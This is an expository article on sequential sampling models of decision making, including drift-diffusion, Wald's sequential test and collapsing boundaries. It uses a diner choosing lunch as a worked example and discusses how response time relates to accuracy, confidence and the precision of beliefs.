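# Sequential sampling models of deliberation: evidence accumulation, response time and the precision of beliefs

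## Samples, beliefs and time: the basic ideas

Sequential sampling models are mathematical models of how a person or an animal makes a decision from noisy information. The decider takes in information piece by piece, keeps a running total, and acts when a stopping rule is met. Psychologists have used these models since the 1960s, mostly to study quick judgments, such as whether a string of letters is a word or which way a cloud of dots is moving. Neuroscientists have since compared them with recordings from single cells in monkeys, and economists apply them to choices between goods. Much of their appeal is that a single process yields the choice, the time it took and the decider's certainty about it. In many experiments, slower decisions are more often wrong, even though more time brings more information, which ought to make beliefs more precise.

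A woman at a lunch counter must choose between soup and a sandwich. She needs to know how much more she would enjoy the soup, a quantity that is negative if she would enjoy the sandwich more. She remembers last week's soup, smells the bread, and notices that it is cold outside. Each of these is a *sample*, a noisy piece of evidence about which option is better and by how much. The running sum of her samples is the *accumulated evidence*. Her *stopping rule* determines when she stops sampling, for example after ten impressions or as soon as the total clearly favors one side. She can keep drawing samples even though the menu stays the same while she thinks. *Sequential Sampling Models in Cognitive Neuroscience* (Forstmann, Ratcliff and Wagenmakers, 2016) gives the example of a chess player, who can see the whole position at a glance but can only work through it bit by bit.

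The time she spends sampling is the *decision time*. An observer measures the *response time*, which also includes the time she needs to read the menu and point at a bowl (the *non-decision time*). Stone (1960), in *Models for choice-reaction time*, split reaction time into input time, decision time and motor time, and applied his models to the decision time alone.

When she stops, she holds a belief about the difference between soup and sandwich. The *precision* of this belief is one divided by its variance, so a narrower belief is more precise. She has also made a choice, and her *confidence* is the probability she assigns to that choice being right.

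### How samples narrow a belief

Suppose that before thinking about it the diner leans neither way, and that her belief about the difference is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with mean 0 and variance 1. Each sample equals the true difference plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 4. A single sample is then a poor guide, since its typical error is 2 and the typical difference between soup and sandwich is only 1. After n samples,

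posterior precision = prior precision + n × precision of one sample

where "posterior" means after taking the samples into account. To see why precisions add, start with the samples alone. The average of n independent samples has noise variance 4/n, and so precision n/4. The prior belief works like one more measurement, with precision 1. The best way to combine independent Gaussian measurements is to weight each by its precision, and the combined estimate then has a precision equal to the sum. In this example the prior is worth exactly four samples, so the posterior variance comes to 4/(n + 4).

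If each sample takes 50 milliseconds, a figure assumed here only for illustration, the belief narrows like this:

| Samples | Decision time | Posterior precision | Posterior variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 s | 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.6 s | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 36 | 1.8 s | 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 |

Each sample adds the same amount of precision but reduces variance by less than the sample before it. The first 0.2 seconds remove 50% of the initial variance, the next 0.4 seconds remove 25%, and the following 1.2 seconds remove only 15%. The first sample lowers the variance from 1 to 0.8, while the thirty-seventh lowers it by about 0.0024, roughly eighty times less. Each further halving takes twice as many samples as the one before. If each second of thinking carries a penalty, these diminishing returns are reason enough to stop at some point.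 These figures assume that the samples are independent. Impressions that repeat one another add less precision than the formula implies.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, use the same rule in continuous time for a person choosing between two goods of unknown value. They also give the posterior mean, which is the average of the prior mean and the evidence, weighted by their precisions. If twelve of the diner's samples average 2 in favor of the soup, her best estimate of the difference is 1.5, because the prior pulls the estimate a quarter of the way back to zero.

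The content of the samples affects the mean and leaves the variance alone. Twelve samples that all point to the soup and twelve that contradict each other leave the same posterior variance, 0.25. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) makes this separation formal for two goods with unknown payoffs: the spread of the belief follows a path that is fixed in advance, while the estimate itself wanders at random. It follows that in this model anyone who knows the prior, the noise and the number of samples can work out how precise the decider's belief is without knowing anything about what she saw. (A decider who is also unsure how noisy her samples are would learn something from their disagreement, but the basic models take the noise as known.)

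### Two things that "certain" can mean

Precision is about a quantity and confidence is about a choice. Everyday speech uses "certain" for both, but either can be high while the other is low.

In the first case, the diner stops after 4 samples and estimates that the soup is better by 1.2. Her belief is still wide, with a standard deviation of 0.71, but nearly all of it lies on the soup's side of zero, and the probability that the soup is better is about 96 per cent. In the second, she takes 36 samples and estimates that the soup is better by 0.03. Her belief is five times as precise as in the first case, and she can be fairly sure that the two options are almost equally good. The probability that the soup is better is therefore only about 54 per cent.

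Confidence here depends on the ratio of the estimated difference between the options to its standard deviation. More samples shrink the standard deviation, which raises confidence if the estimate stays the same, but when the options are nearly equal the estimate tends to settle near zero. The second diner is unsure which lunch is better but can be quite sure that it does not matter much, so Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that she should stop and pick one. Someone who knows in advance how much the options differ, but not which is better, should interpret the same balanced evidence differently. On that assumption one option must be clearly better, so a total near zero after long sampling can only be noise, and the decider is as unsure as at the start.

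### Stopping after a fixed number of samples, or on the evidence

The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of samples in advance and then choose whichever side the total favors. Suppose the soup really is better, by 0.5. With no samples she can only guess, and is right half of the time. She picks the soup 69 per cent of the time with 4 samples, 81 per cent with 12, and 93 per cent with 36. Accuracy rises because the true difference adds up in proportion to the number of samples, n, while the noise grows only with the square root of n. Longer decisions are therefore more often right when difficulty is held fixed, which is called the *speed-accuracy trade-off*. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that this does not require a fixed number of samples. If a bell rang at a random moment and forced her to choose, she would still choose better on average when it rang later, provided its timing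 did not depend on what she had sampled.

If she fixes the number of samples in advance, she has to keep sampling even when the early samples have already given her enough evidence. She can instead set a *boundary*, an amount of accumulated evidence at which she stops. Suppose the soup is better by 1 and she wants to be right 98 per cent of the time. A fixed plan needs about 18 samples. With boundaries at plus and minus 8, and samples arriving almost continuously, she gets the same accuracy from fewer than 8 samples on average. Stone explained the advantage by noting that some discriminations are easy by chance, and a sequential rule lets the decider finish those quickly.

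This kind of stopping rule comes from weapons testing in the Second World War. W. Allen Wallis, who directed the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, heard from an officer that a trial of new ordnance took thousands of rounds, although a "wise and experienced" observer could often tell within a few hundred that the ordnance was hopeless or excellent. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman suspected that a rule for stopping early might beat the standard tests, and took the problem to the mathematician Abraham Wald. Wald was doubtful, but two days later he reported that such tests existed and were more powerful. *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020), on the blog Conversable Economist, quotes Wallis's account at length. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, named accepting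 or rejecting a batch of goods as the most common use. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for deciding between two simple hypotheses, no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average. Stone brought the method into psychology in 1960, with the person in the role of the tester. His model predicts that wrong answers in favor of an option take just as long as right ones, but experimenters rarely find this, according to the drift-diffusion entry in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science. Ratcliff (1978), in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*, supplied the usual remedy. He modeled recognition of a remembered item as a continuous drift of evidence toward one of two boundaries, and let the drift rate, the average speed of that movement, vary from item to item. His theory became the basis of the drift-diffusion model.

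Ratcliff's variation between items is also the easiest way to see how the trade-off can reverse. Suppose half of the diner's lunch decisions are easy, with a difference of 1 between the options, and half are hard, with a difference of 0.25. She cannot tell in advance which kind she faces, so she uses the same boundaries, plus and minus 8, for all of them. She is right 98 per cent of the time on the easy ones, taking 0.39 seconds on average, and 73 per cent of the time on the hard ones, taking 0.74 seconds. Within either kind, her quick decisions are as accurate as her slow ones, which Fudenberg and colleagues prove for any boundary that stays constant over time. But the evidence reaches a boundary sooner when the decision is easy, so easy decisions make up about two-thirds of those she makes at 0.2 seconds and only about a quarter of those she makes at one second. Across both kinds, she is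 right about 90 per cent of the time when she takes 0.2 seconds and about 79 per cent when she takes one second. She is therefore wrong about twice as often after the full second, even though by the variance formula her belief about the difference is three times as precise.

This pattern, in which quicker decisions are more often correct, is called *speed-accuracy complementarity*. It can arise when decisions vary in difficulty. A boundary that narrows over time also produces it, even among equally difficult decisions. The speed-accuracy trade-off still exists in both cases. If the diner moves her boundaries out from 8 to 16, her accuracy on the hard lunches rises from 73 to 88 per cent, but her average decision time rises from 0.74 to about 2.4 seconds. The trade-off appears when she changes how much evidence she requires or when someone else sets the time, whereas the complementarity appears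 when an observer compares the quicker and slower decisions she made under the same rule.

Ratcliff made a similar distinction between time-controlled processing, where a signal or deadline forces the response, and information-controlled processing, where the person waits for enough evidence. Experiments fit this distinction reasonably well. Fudenberg and colleagues cite Swensson's *The elusive tradeoff*, a 1972 set of experiments on difficult visual discriminations, as one of the studies in which slower decisions are worse under ordinary conditions but better when the experimenter pays for speed. Forstmann and colleagues note that errors in hard tasks are often slower than correct answers, and that pressure for speed can reverse this.

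*On the role of time in perceptual decision making* (Lengyel, Popović and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that shows both patterns. Five people saw a few short line segments for between 50 and 600 milliseconds, then reproduced the tilt of one of them with a single pen stroke, drawing a longer stroke the less sure they were. When the experimenters showed the segments for longer, errors and reported uncertainty both fell. But errors and uncertainty were both higher on trials where participants took longer to respond, probably because those trials were harder, with more segments, fainter lines or a lapse of attention. The sample was small, though each participant completed at least 2,700 trials.

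The simple formula does not explain why the gain from longer viewing stopped at about 133 milliseconds. Independent samples from the screen should have kept narrowing the belief, though ever more slowly, for the full 600 milliseconds. A still picture seems to run out of new information early. Lengyel and colleagues suspect that people then spend the remaining time drawing samples from a belief they have already formed. They show that this would also make average error and uncertainty fall roughly in proportion to one over time, down to a minimum set by the belief itself.

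## Accumulation to a fixed boundary: the drift-diffusion model

The diner who wanted to be right 98 per cent of the time stopped when her accumulated evidence reached plus or minus 8. Her boundary follows from Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, provided she knows in advance how much better one lunch is than the other. Suppose she knows that one is better by exactly 1, but has no idea which.

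She can then compare how well each sample fits the two possibilities. Her samples scatter around the true difference with a variance of 4, so a sample of 3 is about 4.5 times as likely if the soup is better as it is if the sandwich is better. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 1.5. A sample of −1 favors the sandwich and has a log ratio of −0.5. Because the samples are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. After these two samples her total is 1.0. If she started with even odds, this total is the logarithm of the odds that the soup is better (here about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73 per cent). She keeps sampling until the total reaches A on one side or −A on the other.

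Wald worked out how large A must be. To be wrong in no more than a share ε of decisions, she sets

A = log((1 − ε)/ε)

The boundary A is 2.2 for 90 per cent accuracy, 3.9 for 98 per cent and 6.9 for 99.9 per cent. The last sample usually carries the total slightly past A, so the true error rate is a little below ε.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no equally accurate test needs fewer samples on average than the sequential probability ratio test. The proof assumes that there are only two possibilities, that the tester knows exactly how the samples would be distributed under each, and that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution throughout. Because the result concerns only the average, a run of contradictory samples can still make a particular test take much longer than one with a fixed number of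 samples.

### From separate samples to a continuous path

Ratcliff's continuous version of the process simplifies the mathematics, because the evidence can no longer jump past a boundary. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, show how Wald's test turns into it as samples become smaller and more frequent. Write x for the accumulated evidence, m for the drift rate and s for the size of the noise. In a very short time dt, the evidence changes by

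dx = m dt + s dW

where dW is Gaussian noise with variance dt. If nothing stopped the process, x would after a time t have a Gaussian distribution with mean mt and variance s²t.

The diner knows m but not its sign, which is positive if the soup is better and negative if the sandwich is. Her log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the two Gaussian densities at x:

log-odds = [(x + mt)² − (x − mt)²] / (2s²t) = 4mtx / (2s²t) = 2mx/s²

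A given total of evidence is just as convincing after a tenth of a second as after ten seconds. More time makes a large total easier to reach by chance, but it also makes it easier to reach because the favored option is correct, and these two effects cancel.

If she stops at b or −b, her log-odds at that moment are always 2mb/s² in favor of the option she picks. Turned into a probability, this is also how often she is right:

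accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2mb/s²))

The mean decision time takes one more step. The evidence moves toward the correct boundary at an average speed of m, so its average final position is m times the average decision time. But every decision ends at b if she is right or at −b if she is wrong, so the average final position is also b times the share of right decisions minus the share of wrong ones. That difference is tanh(mb/s²), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, and so

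mean decision time = (b/m) × tanh(mb/s²)

With m = s = 1, the two formulas give the following figures. The last column shows how long she would have to sample to reach the same accuracy if she fixed the time in advance.

| Boundary b | Accuracy | Mean decision time | Fixed time for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 1.93 | 4.40 |
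| 3 | 99.8% | 2.99 | 7.90 |

Raising the boundary from 1 to 2 cuts the error rate from 11.9 to 1.8 per cent, but decisions take about two and a half times as long. The advantage over deciding after a fixed time grows as the boundary rises.

Only the ratios m/s (the signal-to-noise ratio) and b/s matter. Doubling the drift rate, the noise and the boundary together changes no choice or decision time, so anyone who fits the model to data has to fix one of them (Ratcliff sets the noise at 0.1). To keep the same accuracy with a quarter of the signal-to-noise ratio, the diner needs sixteen times as long. If she knew that soup and sandwich differed by only 0.25, she would have to move her boundaries from 8 to 32 to be right 98 per cent of the time, and at 50 milliseconds per sample she would need more than six seconds on average.

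As the drift rate falls to zero, accuracy falls to 50 per cent and the mean decision time rises to a ceiling of b²/s². Wald's guarantee can then fail. Suppose the diner believes that the options differ by 1 and wants to be right 99.75 per cent of the time. A fixed plan needs about 32 samples. If the two lunches are equally good, her sequential test takes 36 samples on average, more than the fixed plan. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Diffusion Decision Model*, consider this a serious limit. Most settings mix easy and hard decisions, and nobody can set the best boundary for a decision without first knowing how hard it is.

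Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, tested the two formulas with moving dots. On each trial, some share of the dots moved together to the left or right while the rest jumped about at random, and observers moved their eyes to a target on the side they judged correct. Palmer and colleagues assumed that the drift rate was proportional to the share of dots moving together. Under that assumption, one measure of sensitivity governs both accuracy and response time, so the two have to change in step. According to the formulas, the motion strength at which response time reaches the midpoint of its range should be about 3.5 times the strength at which accuracy reaches its midpoint. When the two curves were allowed separate sensitivities, this ratio averaged 3.4 across six observers.

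In a further experiment, two of the three experimenters served as observers and aimed for an average response time of 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds on the hardest displays. The fitted boundary (in units of the noise) rose from near 0.5 to 1.3, so the ceiling on decision time increased about sevenfold, from 0.25 to 1.7 seconds. Sensitivity changed little, from 28 to 25. The fit was worse at the slowest setting, where the ratio fell to 2.5 for both observers. Letting drift grow slightly faster than motion strength removed most of this misfit.

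### Equal confidence at every response time

Every decision ends at b or −b, and time has cancelled from the log-odds, so all decisions at a known level of difficulty end at the same confidence. The diner is 98.2 per cent sure whether she decides in a fifth of a second or in two seconds, so her response time carries no information about her certainty.

The precision of her belief when she stops also doesn't depend on how long she took. She believes that the difference is either 1 or −1, and when she stops she assigns 98.2 per cent to one of these and 1.8 per cent to the other, which gives a variance of 0.07. While she is still thinking, the variance can increase. If her evidence climbs to 6 and then falls back to zero, the variance goes from 0.18 back up to 1, its value before the first sample. The variance now depends only on the content of the samples, whereas when she did not know the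 size of the difference it depended only on their number.

People very rarely know the size of the difference when they make a real decision. The result is still a useful baseline, because any link between response time and certainty must come from something the simple model leaves out, which may be uncertainty about difficulty, a moving boundary, or variation from one decision to the next.

### The shape of response times, and two more parameters

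Decision times in the model have a long right tail. With m = s = b = 1, the fastest tenth of decisions finish within 0.23 time units and half finish within 0.59, but the slowest tenth take longer than 1.52. Time is distance divided by speed, so each equal drop in speed adds a longer delay than the one before. A path that averages a speed of 4 covers a distance of 1 in 0.25 time units, and paths at 3, 2 and 1 need 0.33, 0.5 and 1. Measured response times in simple two-choice tasks have the same long right tail, which Forstmann and colleagues count among the law-like patterns that any model of such decisions must reproduce.

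The shape of the response time distribution also helps to tell parameters apart. A lower drift rate and a wider boundary both lengthen the average response time, but a lower drift rate mostly stretches the tail, while a wider boundary also noticeably delays the fastest responses. For this reason Ratcliff and colleagues insist on fitting the whole distribution. In one letter-discrimination experiment, the model matched the median response times well but missed the fastest and slowest responses by several hundred milliseconds.

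Non-decision time shifts the whole distribution to the right and has no effect on accuracy. The tutorial *The Basic Drift Diffusion Model* puts the motor part at about 80 milliseconds, with some tens of milliseconds more for signals to travel from the eye and the brain to recognize what is there. Estimates from fitted data are larger; Palmer and colleagues found an average of 347 milliseconds. On an easy task, non-decision time can be most of the response time. It also complicates comparisons between people. Older adults respond more slowly, but according to Ratcliff and colleagues, their drift rates are no lower in many tasks, and they set wider boundaries and have longer non-decision times.

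The last of the four main parameters is the *starting point*. So far the evidence has started midway between the boundaries, which is right if both options are equally likely to be better. Suppose the soup has turned out better on three days out of four. The diner's log-odds are then 1.1 before she draws any samples, so in her units the evidence starts at 2.2, with the soup boundary at 8. She will choose the soup sooner and more often, and she will take longer on the days she chooses the sandwich. She still stops at 98.2 per cent confidence for either option. When experimenters make one answer correct more often, the starting point usually moves toward that answer. If they instead pay more for one answer, the drift rate shifts too.

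### Slow errors and fast errors

In the model described so far, errors and correct responses have the same distribution of response times when the starting point is midway between the boundaries. Ratcliff and colleagues state that experimenters never observe this. Errors are reliably slower than correct responses when the task is hard and people are careful, and faster when the task is easy and people hurry. The standard remedy is to let the parameters vary from trial to trial, even when the stimulus is nominally the same.

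Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, explain slow errors with a mixture of two drift rates. With the high one, a person is right 95 per cent of the time and takes 400 milliseconds on average. With the low one, the person is right 80 per cent of the time and takes 600 milliseconds. Errors and correct responses take the same average time within each drift rate, but four out of five errors come from the low one, so the average error takes 560 milliseconds overall and the average correct response only 491.

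Variation in the starting point has the opposite effect, making errors faster than correct responses. Take m = s = b = 1 again, and let the evidence start at 0.5 on half of the trials and at −0.5 on the other half. The decider is wrong on 3 per cent of the trials that start near the correct boundary and on 36 per cent of those that start near the wrong one. In most errors, therefore, the evidence has only a short way to travel, and errors take 0.46 time units on average, against 0.65 for correct responses. The starting point could vary because of the sequence of recent trials, or because a person begins to accumulate noise before the stimulus appears.

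Ratcliff introduced varying drift for a different reason. In a memory task, a person may well have stored the same word better on one occasion than on another. Varying drift also solved a problem with tasks in which a signal forces the response at a set time. With a fixed drift rate, accuracy would climb toward 100 per cent as the signal came later, but in experiments it levels off. If drift varies across trials with mean v and standard deviation η, the evidence at time t has mean vt and variance s²t + η²t². The ratio of mean to standard deviation then never exceeds v/η. With v = 0.1 and η = 0.08, values typical of the experiment described below, accuracy cannot exceed about 89 per cent, however late the signal comes. Accuracy levels off because more time averages out the noise within a trial but does not improve the information the trial started with.

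Ratcliff and colleagues defend letting drift rates vary from trial to trial against the objection that this just adds parameters until the model fits. They argue that signal detection theory, the standard account of accuracy in perception, has always assumed that signals vary in strength across trials, and almost nobody objects to it there. They also point to a task in which people told faces from cars, where scalp recordings could be used to separate trials with higher and lower drift rates. The added flexibility is also limited, because the same few parameters have to fit accuracy, the speed of errors and the full spread of response times at once. Still, slow errors alone do not establish that drift varies, since boundaries that narrow during a decision also produce them.

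When the model's parameters vary across trials, response time predicts accuracy even if the stimulus stays the same, and the direction of the relationship depends on how cautious the person is. Bogacz and colleagues fitted the model to one participant who judged moving dots of constant difficulty in blocks with different delays between trials. In blocks where the participant hurried, the fitted boundary was 0.16, barely outside the range of starting points, which extended to 0.14. Errors were faster than correct responses, so longer decisions were more likely to be right. In blocks where each error brought an extra delay, the boundary was 0.26 and errors were slower than correct responses, so longer decisions were less likely to be right.

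### A brightness experiment

In Ratcliff and Rouder's best-known test, three people from Northwestern University each completed 8,160 trials over ten sessions. On every trial they saw a square of gray, black and white pixels and decided whether its brightness was "high" or "low". The proportion of white among the black and white pixels took one of 33 values, from none to all. It was drawn from one of two overlapping distributions, centered on 37.5 and 62.5 per cent white, and after answering, participants learned whether their answer matched the distribution used. A square with half of these pixels white could come from either distribution, so nobody could be right every time.

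The instructions changed every 204 trials. In speed blocks, a "too slow" message followed any response that took longer than 550 milliseconds. In accuracy blocks, a "bad error" message followed mistakes on the very bright and very dark squares.

Under speed instructions, response times stayed near 400 milliseconds whatever the difficulty. Under accuracy instructions, they ranged from about 500 to 900 milliseconds. For the participant K.R., correct responses in the accuracy blocks took about 450 milliseconds on the easiest squares and 750 to 850 on harder ones. Errors were faster than correct responses on the easiest squares (350 to 400 milliseconds) and slower on the harder ones (900 to 1,000). Both patterns in one person's data from the same blocks were very hard to produce with earlier models.

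Ratcliff and Rouder fitted both kinds of block by changing only the boundary. The table gives the boundary in units of the noise and the maximum mean decision time, which is b²/s² when a square gives no evidence either way and drift does not vary.

| Participant | Boundary, speed blocks | Boundary, accuracy blocks | Ceiling, speed blocks | Ceiling, accuracy blocks | Non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
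| N.H. | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.16 s | 0.64 s | 0.26 s |
| J.F. | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.16 s | 0.55 s | 0.27 s |
| K.R. | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.13 s | 0.86 s | 0.23 s |

The ceilings explain why response times varied so little with difficulty in the speed blocks. Even the most ambiguous square took K.R. only 0.13 seconds of decision time, so easy squares could not be much faster. The simple formulas also imply that, for a square with a drift rate equal to the noise, the extra caution would raise K.R.'s accuracy from 67 to 87 per cent and the mean decision time from 0.13 to 0.68 seconds.

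The fitted drift rates were nearly a straight-line function of the probability that a square came from the bright distribution. They were the same in the speed and accuracy blocks, so the instructions changed how much evidence people demanded and left the quality of the evidence alone. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, report the same division in their own experiments, where difficulty affected the drift rate and instructions affected the boundaries. (Ratcliff and colleagues note that extreme pressure for speed can reduce the drift rate as well.)

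The sample was only three people, though the pattern held for each of them. The time scale is a more important limit. Ratcliff and Rouder intend the model for decisions that typically take less than a second, and they suspect that much longer ones consist of several attempts, perhaps with different information or a different boundary each time. If so, a person who thinks about lunch for ten seconds may not follow a single path to a boundary.

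### Other ways to accumulate

*Race models* replace the single total with a separate accumulator for each option. The first to reach a preset level wins, so the soup wins when it reaches 8, whether the sandwich is at 1 or 7. If the decider knows the two average rates, the log-odds depend on the gap between the accumulators, which, unlike in the drift-diffusion model, can differ each time a decision ends. The loser gains evidence over time too, so slow races tend to end close. Longer decisions therefore end with lower confidence on average, even when all decisions are equally difficult. Bogacz and colleagues compared six models and found that the race model was the only one they could not reduce to the drift-diffusion model. It is therefore not optimal in Wald's sense, and needs more time on average for the same accuracy.

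Marius Usher and James McClelland's *leaky competing accumulator* of 2001 keeps the separate totals but adds two forces. Each total decays at a rate k, and each suppresses the other with a strength w. The difference between the totals then follows the drift-diffusion equation with one extra term:

dx = (λx + m) dt + s dW, with λ = w − k

If decay and suppression balance, λ is zero and the extra term vanishes. When both are also strong, the whole model behaves almost exactly like drift-diffusion. If decay is stronger, old evidence fades and late samples count for more. If suppression is stronger, an early lead reinforces itself and late samples hardly count. Either imbalance limits accuracy when a signal forces the choice. Waiting longer cannot raise it beyond what perfect accumulation would reach in 2/|λ| time units, so a slow decision can rest on no more evidence than a fairly quick one.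 With m = s = 1 and λ = −1, the limit is two time units, or 92 per cent accuracy, however long the person waits.

*Decision field theory*, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, describes where the samples come from when a person weighs options with several possible outcomes. Attention moves from one consequence to another, and each moment adds some preference for the option that looks better on the consequence being considered. The diner thinks of the soup's warmth, then of how filling the sandwich would be, then of the price. Preferences build up, with leak or growth of the kind λ describes, until one of them reaches a boundary. The randomness comes from what she happens to think of. If one option's attractive features come to mind early and the other's only later, a low boundary and a high boundary can lead to opposite choices, so time pressure can reverse a preference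 as well as make it noisier.

In later versions of the theory, similar options suppress each other more strongly than dissimilar ones. This accounts for a well-known finding in consumer choice, that adding a slightly worse version of the soup to the menu makes people more likely to pick the original soup. Because the suppression takes time to build up, the theory predicts that the effect grows with deliberation time. Experiments have confirmed this and have also found that time pressure weakens the effect.

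## When the size of the difference is unknown: falling variance and narrowing boundaries

The fixed boundary was best for a diner who knew in advance how much better one lunch was than the other. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) drop this assumption in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*. In their *uncertain-difference model*, the decider has to learn both which option is better and by how much. That change alone makes the best boundary narrow over time, even if every second of thinking carries the same penalty.

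### Learning two values at once

Write θ₁ for the value of the soup and θ₂ for the value of the sandwich. Before she thinks about either, the diner's beliefs about them are independent and Gaussian, with the same mean X₀ and the same variance σ₀². While she samples, evidence about each option accumulates at a drift rate equal to its value:

dZᵢ = θᵢ dt + α dBᵢ

where α is the size of the noise and dBᵢ is Gaussian noise with variance dt. After a time t, her belief about option i is Gaussian with

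mean Xᵢ(t) = (X₀/σ₀² + Zᵢ(t)/α²) / (1/σ₀² + t/α²)

variance σ²(t) = 1 / (1/σ₀² + t/α²)

This is the continuous-time form of the rule that precisions add, so the variance again depends only on elapsed time. The difference between the two totals, Z₁ − Z₂, follows an ordinary drift-diffusion path with drift rate θ₁ − θ₂ and noise α√2. The model therefore has the same evidence process as the standard model and differs only in what the decider believes about the drift rate beforehand.

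When she stops, she takes the option with the higher mean. Each unit of time costs her c, so she chooses the stopping rule that makes

E[max(X₁, X₂) − c × decision time]

as large as possible. Fudenberg and colleagues prefer a constant cost to discounting because in the laboratory people get their rewards at the end of the session, and a decision takes only seconds. They also prove that this objective leads to the same decisions as one the statistician Herman Chernoff studied in 1961, in which the decider minimizes the cost of sampling plus her regret at having picked the worse option. The two differ only by the payoff she would get if she knew both values from the start, which doesn't depend on when she stops.

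The diner could also choose which lunch to think about. Fudenberg and colleagues show that, if her total attention is limited and she can switch freely, she does best to divide it equally at every moment. The variance of her belief about the difference is the sum of the variances for the two options. The more she has thought about one option, the less further thought reduces its variance, so an even split reduces the sum fastest. Take σ₀ = α = 1. After three units of time, equal attention leaves a variance of 0.5 for the difference. If she had thought only about the soup, it would be 1.14, because she would have learned nothing about the sandwich.

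### Why the required gap shrinks to zero

The best rule is to stop as soon as the gap between the two posterior means reaches a required size k(t), which falls steadily and approaches zero.

More sampling is worth paying for only if it might change her mind. As evidence comes in, the gap between her two estimates wanders up and down, but it wanders less and less, because each new piece of evidence counts for less against all the earlier evidence. The variance of its movement per unit of time is

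v(t) = 2σ⁴(t)/α²

which, with σ₀ = α = 1, is 2 at the start, 0.5 at time 1 and 0.02 at time 9.

A rough calculation turns this into a required gap. Suppose that at some late moment the two options look equally good to her, and treat v as constant from then on. If she samples until one option is ahead by k, she gains k/2 on average compared with picking at random now. Getting there takes k²/v on average, by the same formula that gave the ceiling on decision time in the fixed-boundary model, and so costs ck²/v. The net gain, k/2 − ck²/v, is largest when k = v/(4c), or

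k(t) ≈ 1 / (2cα²(1/σ₀² + t/α²)²)

This is also the approximation that Fudenberg and colleagues reach by a more rigorous route, using results that the statistician J. A. Bather published in 1962. They prove that it becomes accurate as t grows. To express it as a boundary on the accumulated evidence Z₁ − Z₂, one multiplies by α²/σ²(t), which gives 1/(2c(1/σ₀² + t/α²)). (Fudenberg and colleagues printed this second formula with an extra α² in the denominator in their 2015 preprint. The published version corrects it, and it makes no difference when α is 1.)

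With σ₀ = α = 1 and c = 0.05, the formula gives the figures in the third column below. The last two columns come from solving the same stopping problem numerically and are approximate.

| Time | Variance of the belief about each option | Required gap, late-time formula | Required gap, numerical solution | Boundary on accumulated evidence, numerical solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
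| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The formula gives far too high a value early on because it assumes that her estimates will keep moving at their current speed. At time 0 it implies that she will sample for 50 units of time on average, but her estimates would almost stop moving long before then. At time 9 it implies that she will sample for only another half a unit, during which the variance barely changes, so the error is small.

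The required gap shrinks from the first moment, but the boundary on accumulated evidence hardly moves until after time 1. The gap and the boundary can behave differently because the same total of evidence shifts her estimates less the longer she has been sampling. Fudenberg and colleagues find parameters for which the evidence boundary even rises at first, so they warn against assuming a smoothly falling curve because it seems intuitive. They prove that the boundary falls to zero in the long run, roughly in proportion to 1/t.

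The required gap has to shrink all the way to zero because the diner thinks the two lunches may be almost exactly equal. If it stopped shrinking at some positive value, she might never reach it and keep deliberating forever. This worry doesn't arise in the fixed-boundary model because she is sure that the options differ by 1.

The decision maker has two reasons to lower her standard over time. Her estimates become harder to move, and a long wait without a clear leader suggests that the options are about equally good, so she would lose little by choosing wrongly. Bather also studied a problem in which only the first reason applies, because the reward for a right answer is known but the quality of the evidence is not. The boundary still falls to zero in that problem, but only in proportion to 1/√t.

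The cost of time and the prior variance shift the whole curve. A higher cost lowers the required gap at every moment, so the diner decides sooner and is right less often. A larger prior variance makes her more patient. Fudenberg and colleagues expect people to think longer about two houses than about two lunches that differ by the same amount, because houses vary more in value, so they have more to gain from finding out which is better.

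A late decision in this model therefore rests on a much more precise belief, and she reaches it with a much smaller lead.

### When slower decisions are less accurate

Suppose someone makes the same decision many times, with the same true difference each time and symmetric boundaries. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the share of right answers then falls with decision time if the boundaries narrow, stays level if they are constant, and rises if they widen.

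The proof takes the log-odds for a fixed boundary, 2mb/s², and replaces b with the boundary's current height, b(t). The fact that the decider did not stop earlier adds no information, because every path that stays inside the boundaries and ends at b(t) has a mirror image that stays inside and ends at −b(t), and once a path's end point is fixed, the drift rate does not affect the probability of its route. For given m and s, accuracy therefore depends only on the boundary's height when the decider stops. With m = s = 1, accuracy falls from 98 to 73 per cent as the boundary narrows from 2 to 0.5.

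Most data mix decisions of different difficulty, which further lowers the accuracy of slow decisions. If the true differences have a Gaussian distribution centered on zero, Fudenberg and colleagues show that accuracy rises and falls with the product of the boundary and σ(t), the standard deviation of the belief. Because σ(t) always falls, accuracy falls even with a fixed boundary. To keep accuracy level when σ₀ = α = 1, the boundary would have to double by time 3 and more than triple by time 9. They prove that the best boundary never widens faster than the rate that keeps accuracy level, so when all decisions are pooled, an optimal decider's slower decisions are no more accurate than her faster ones.

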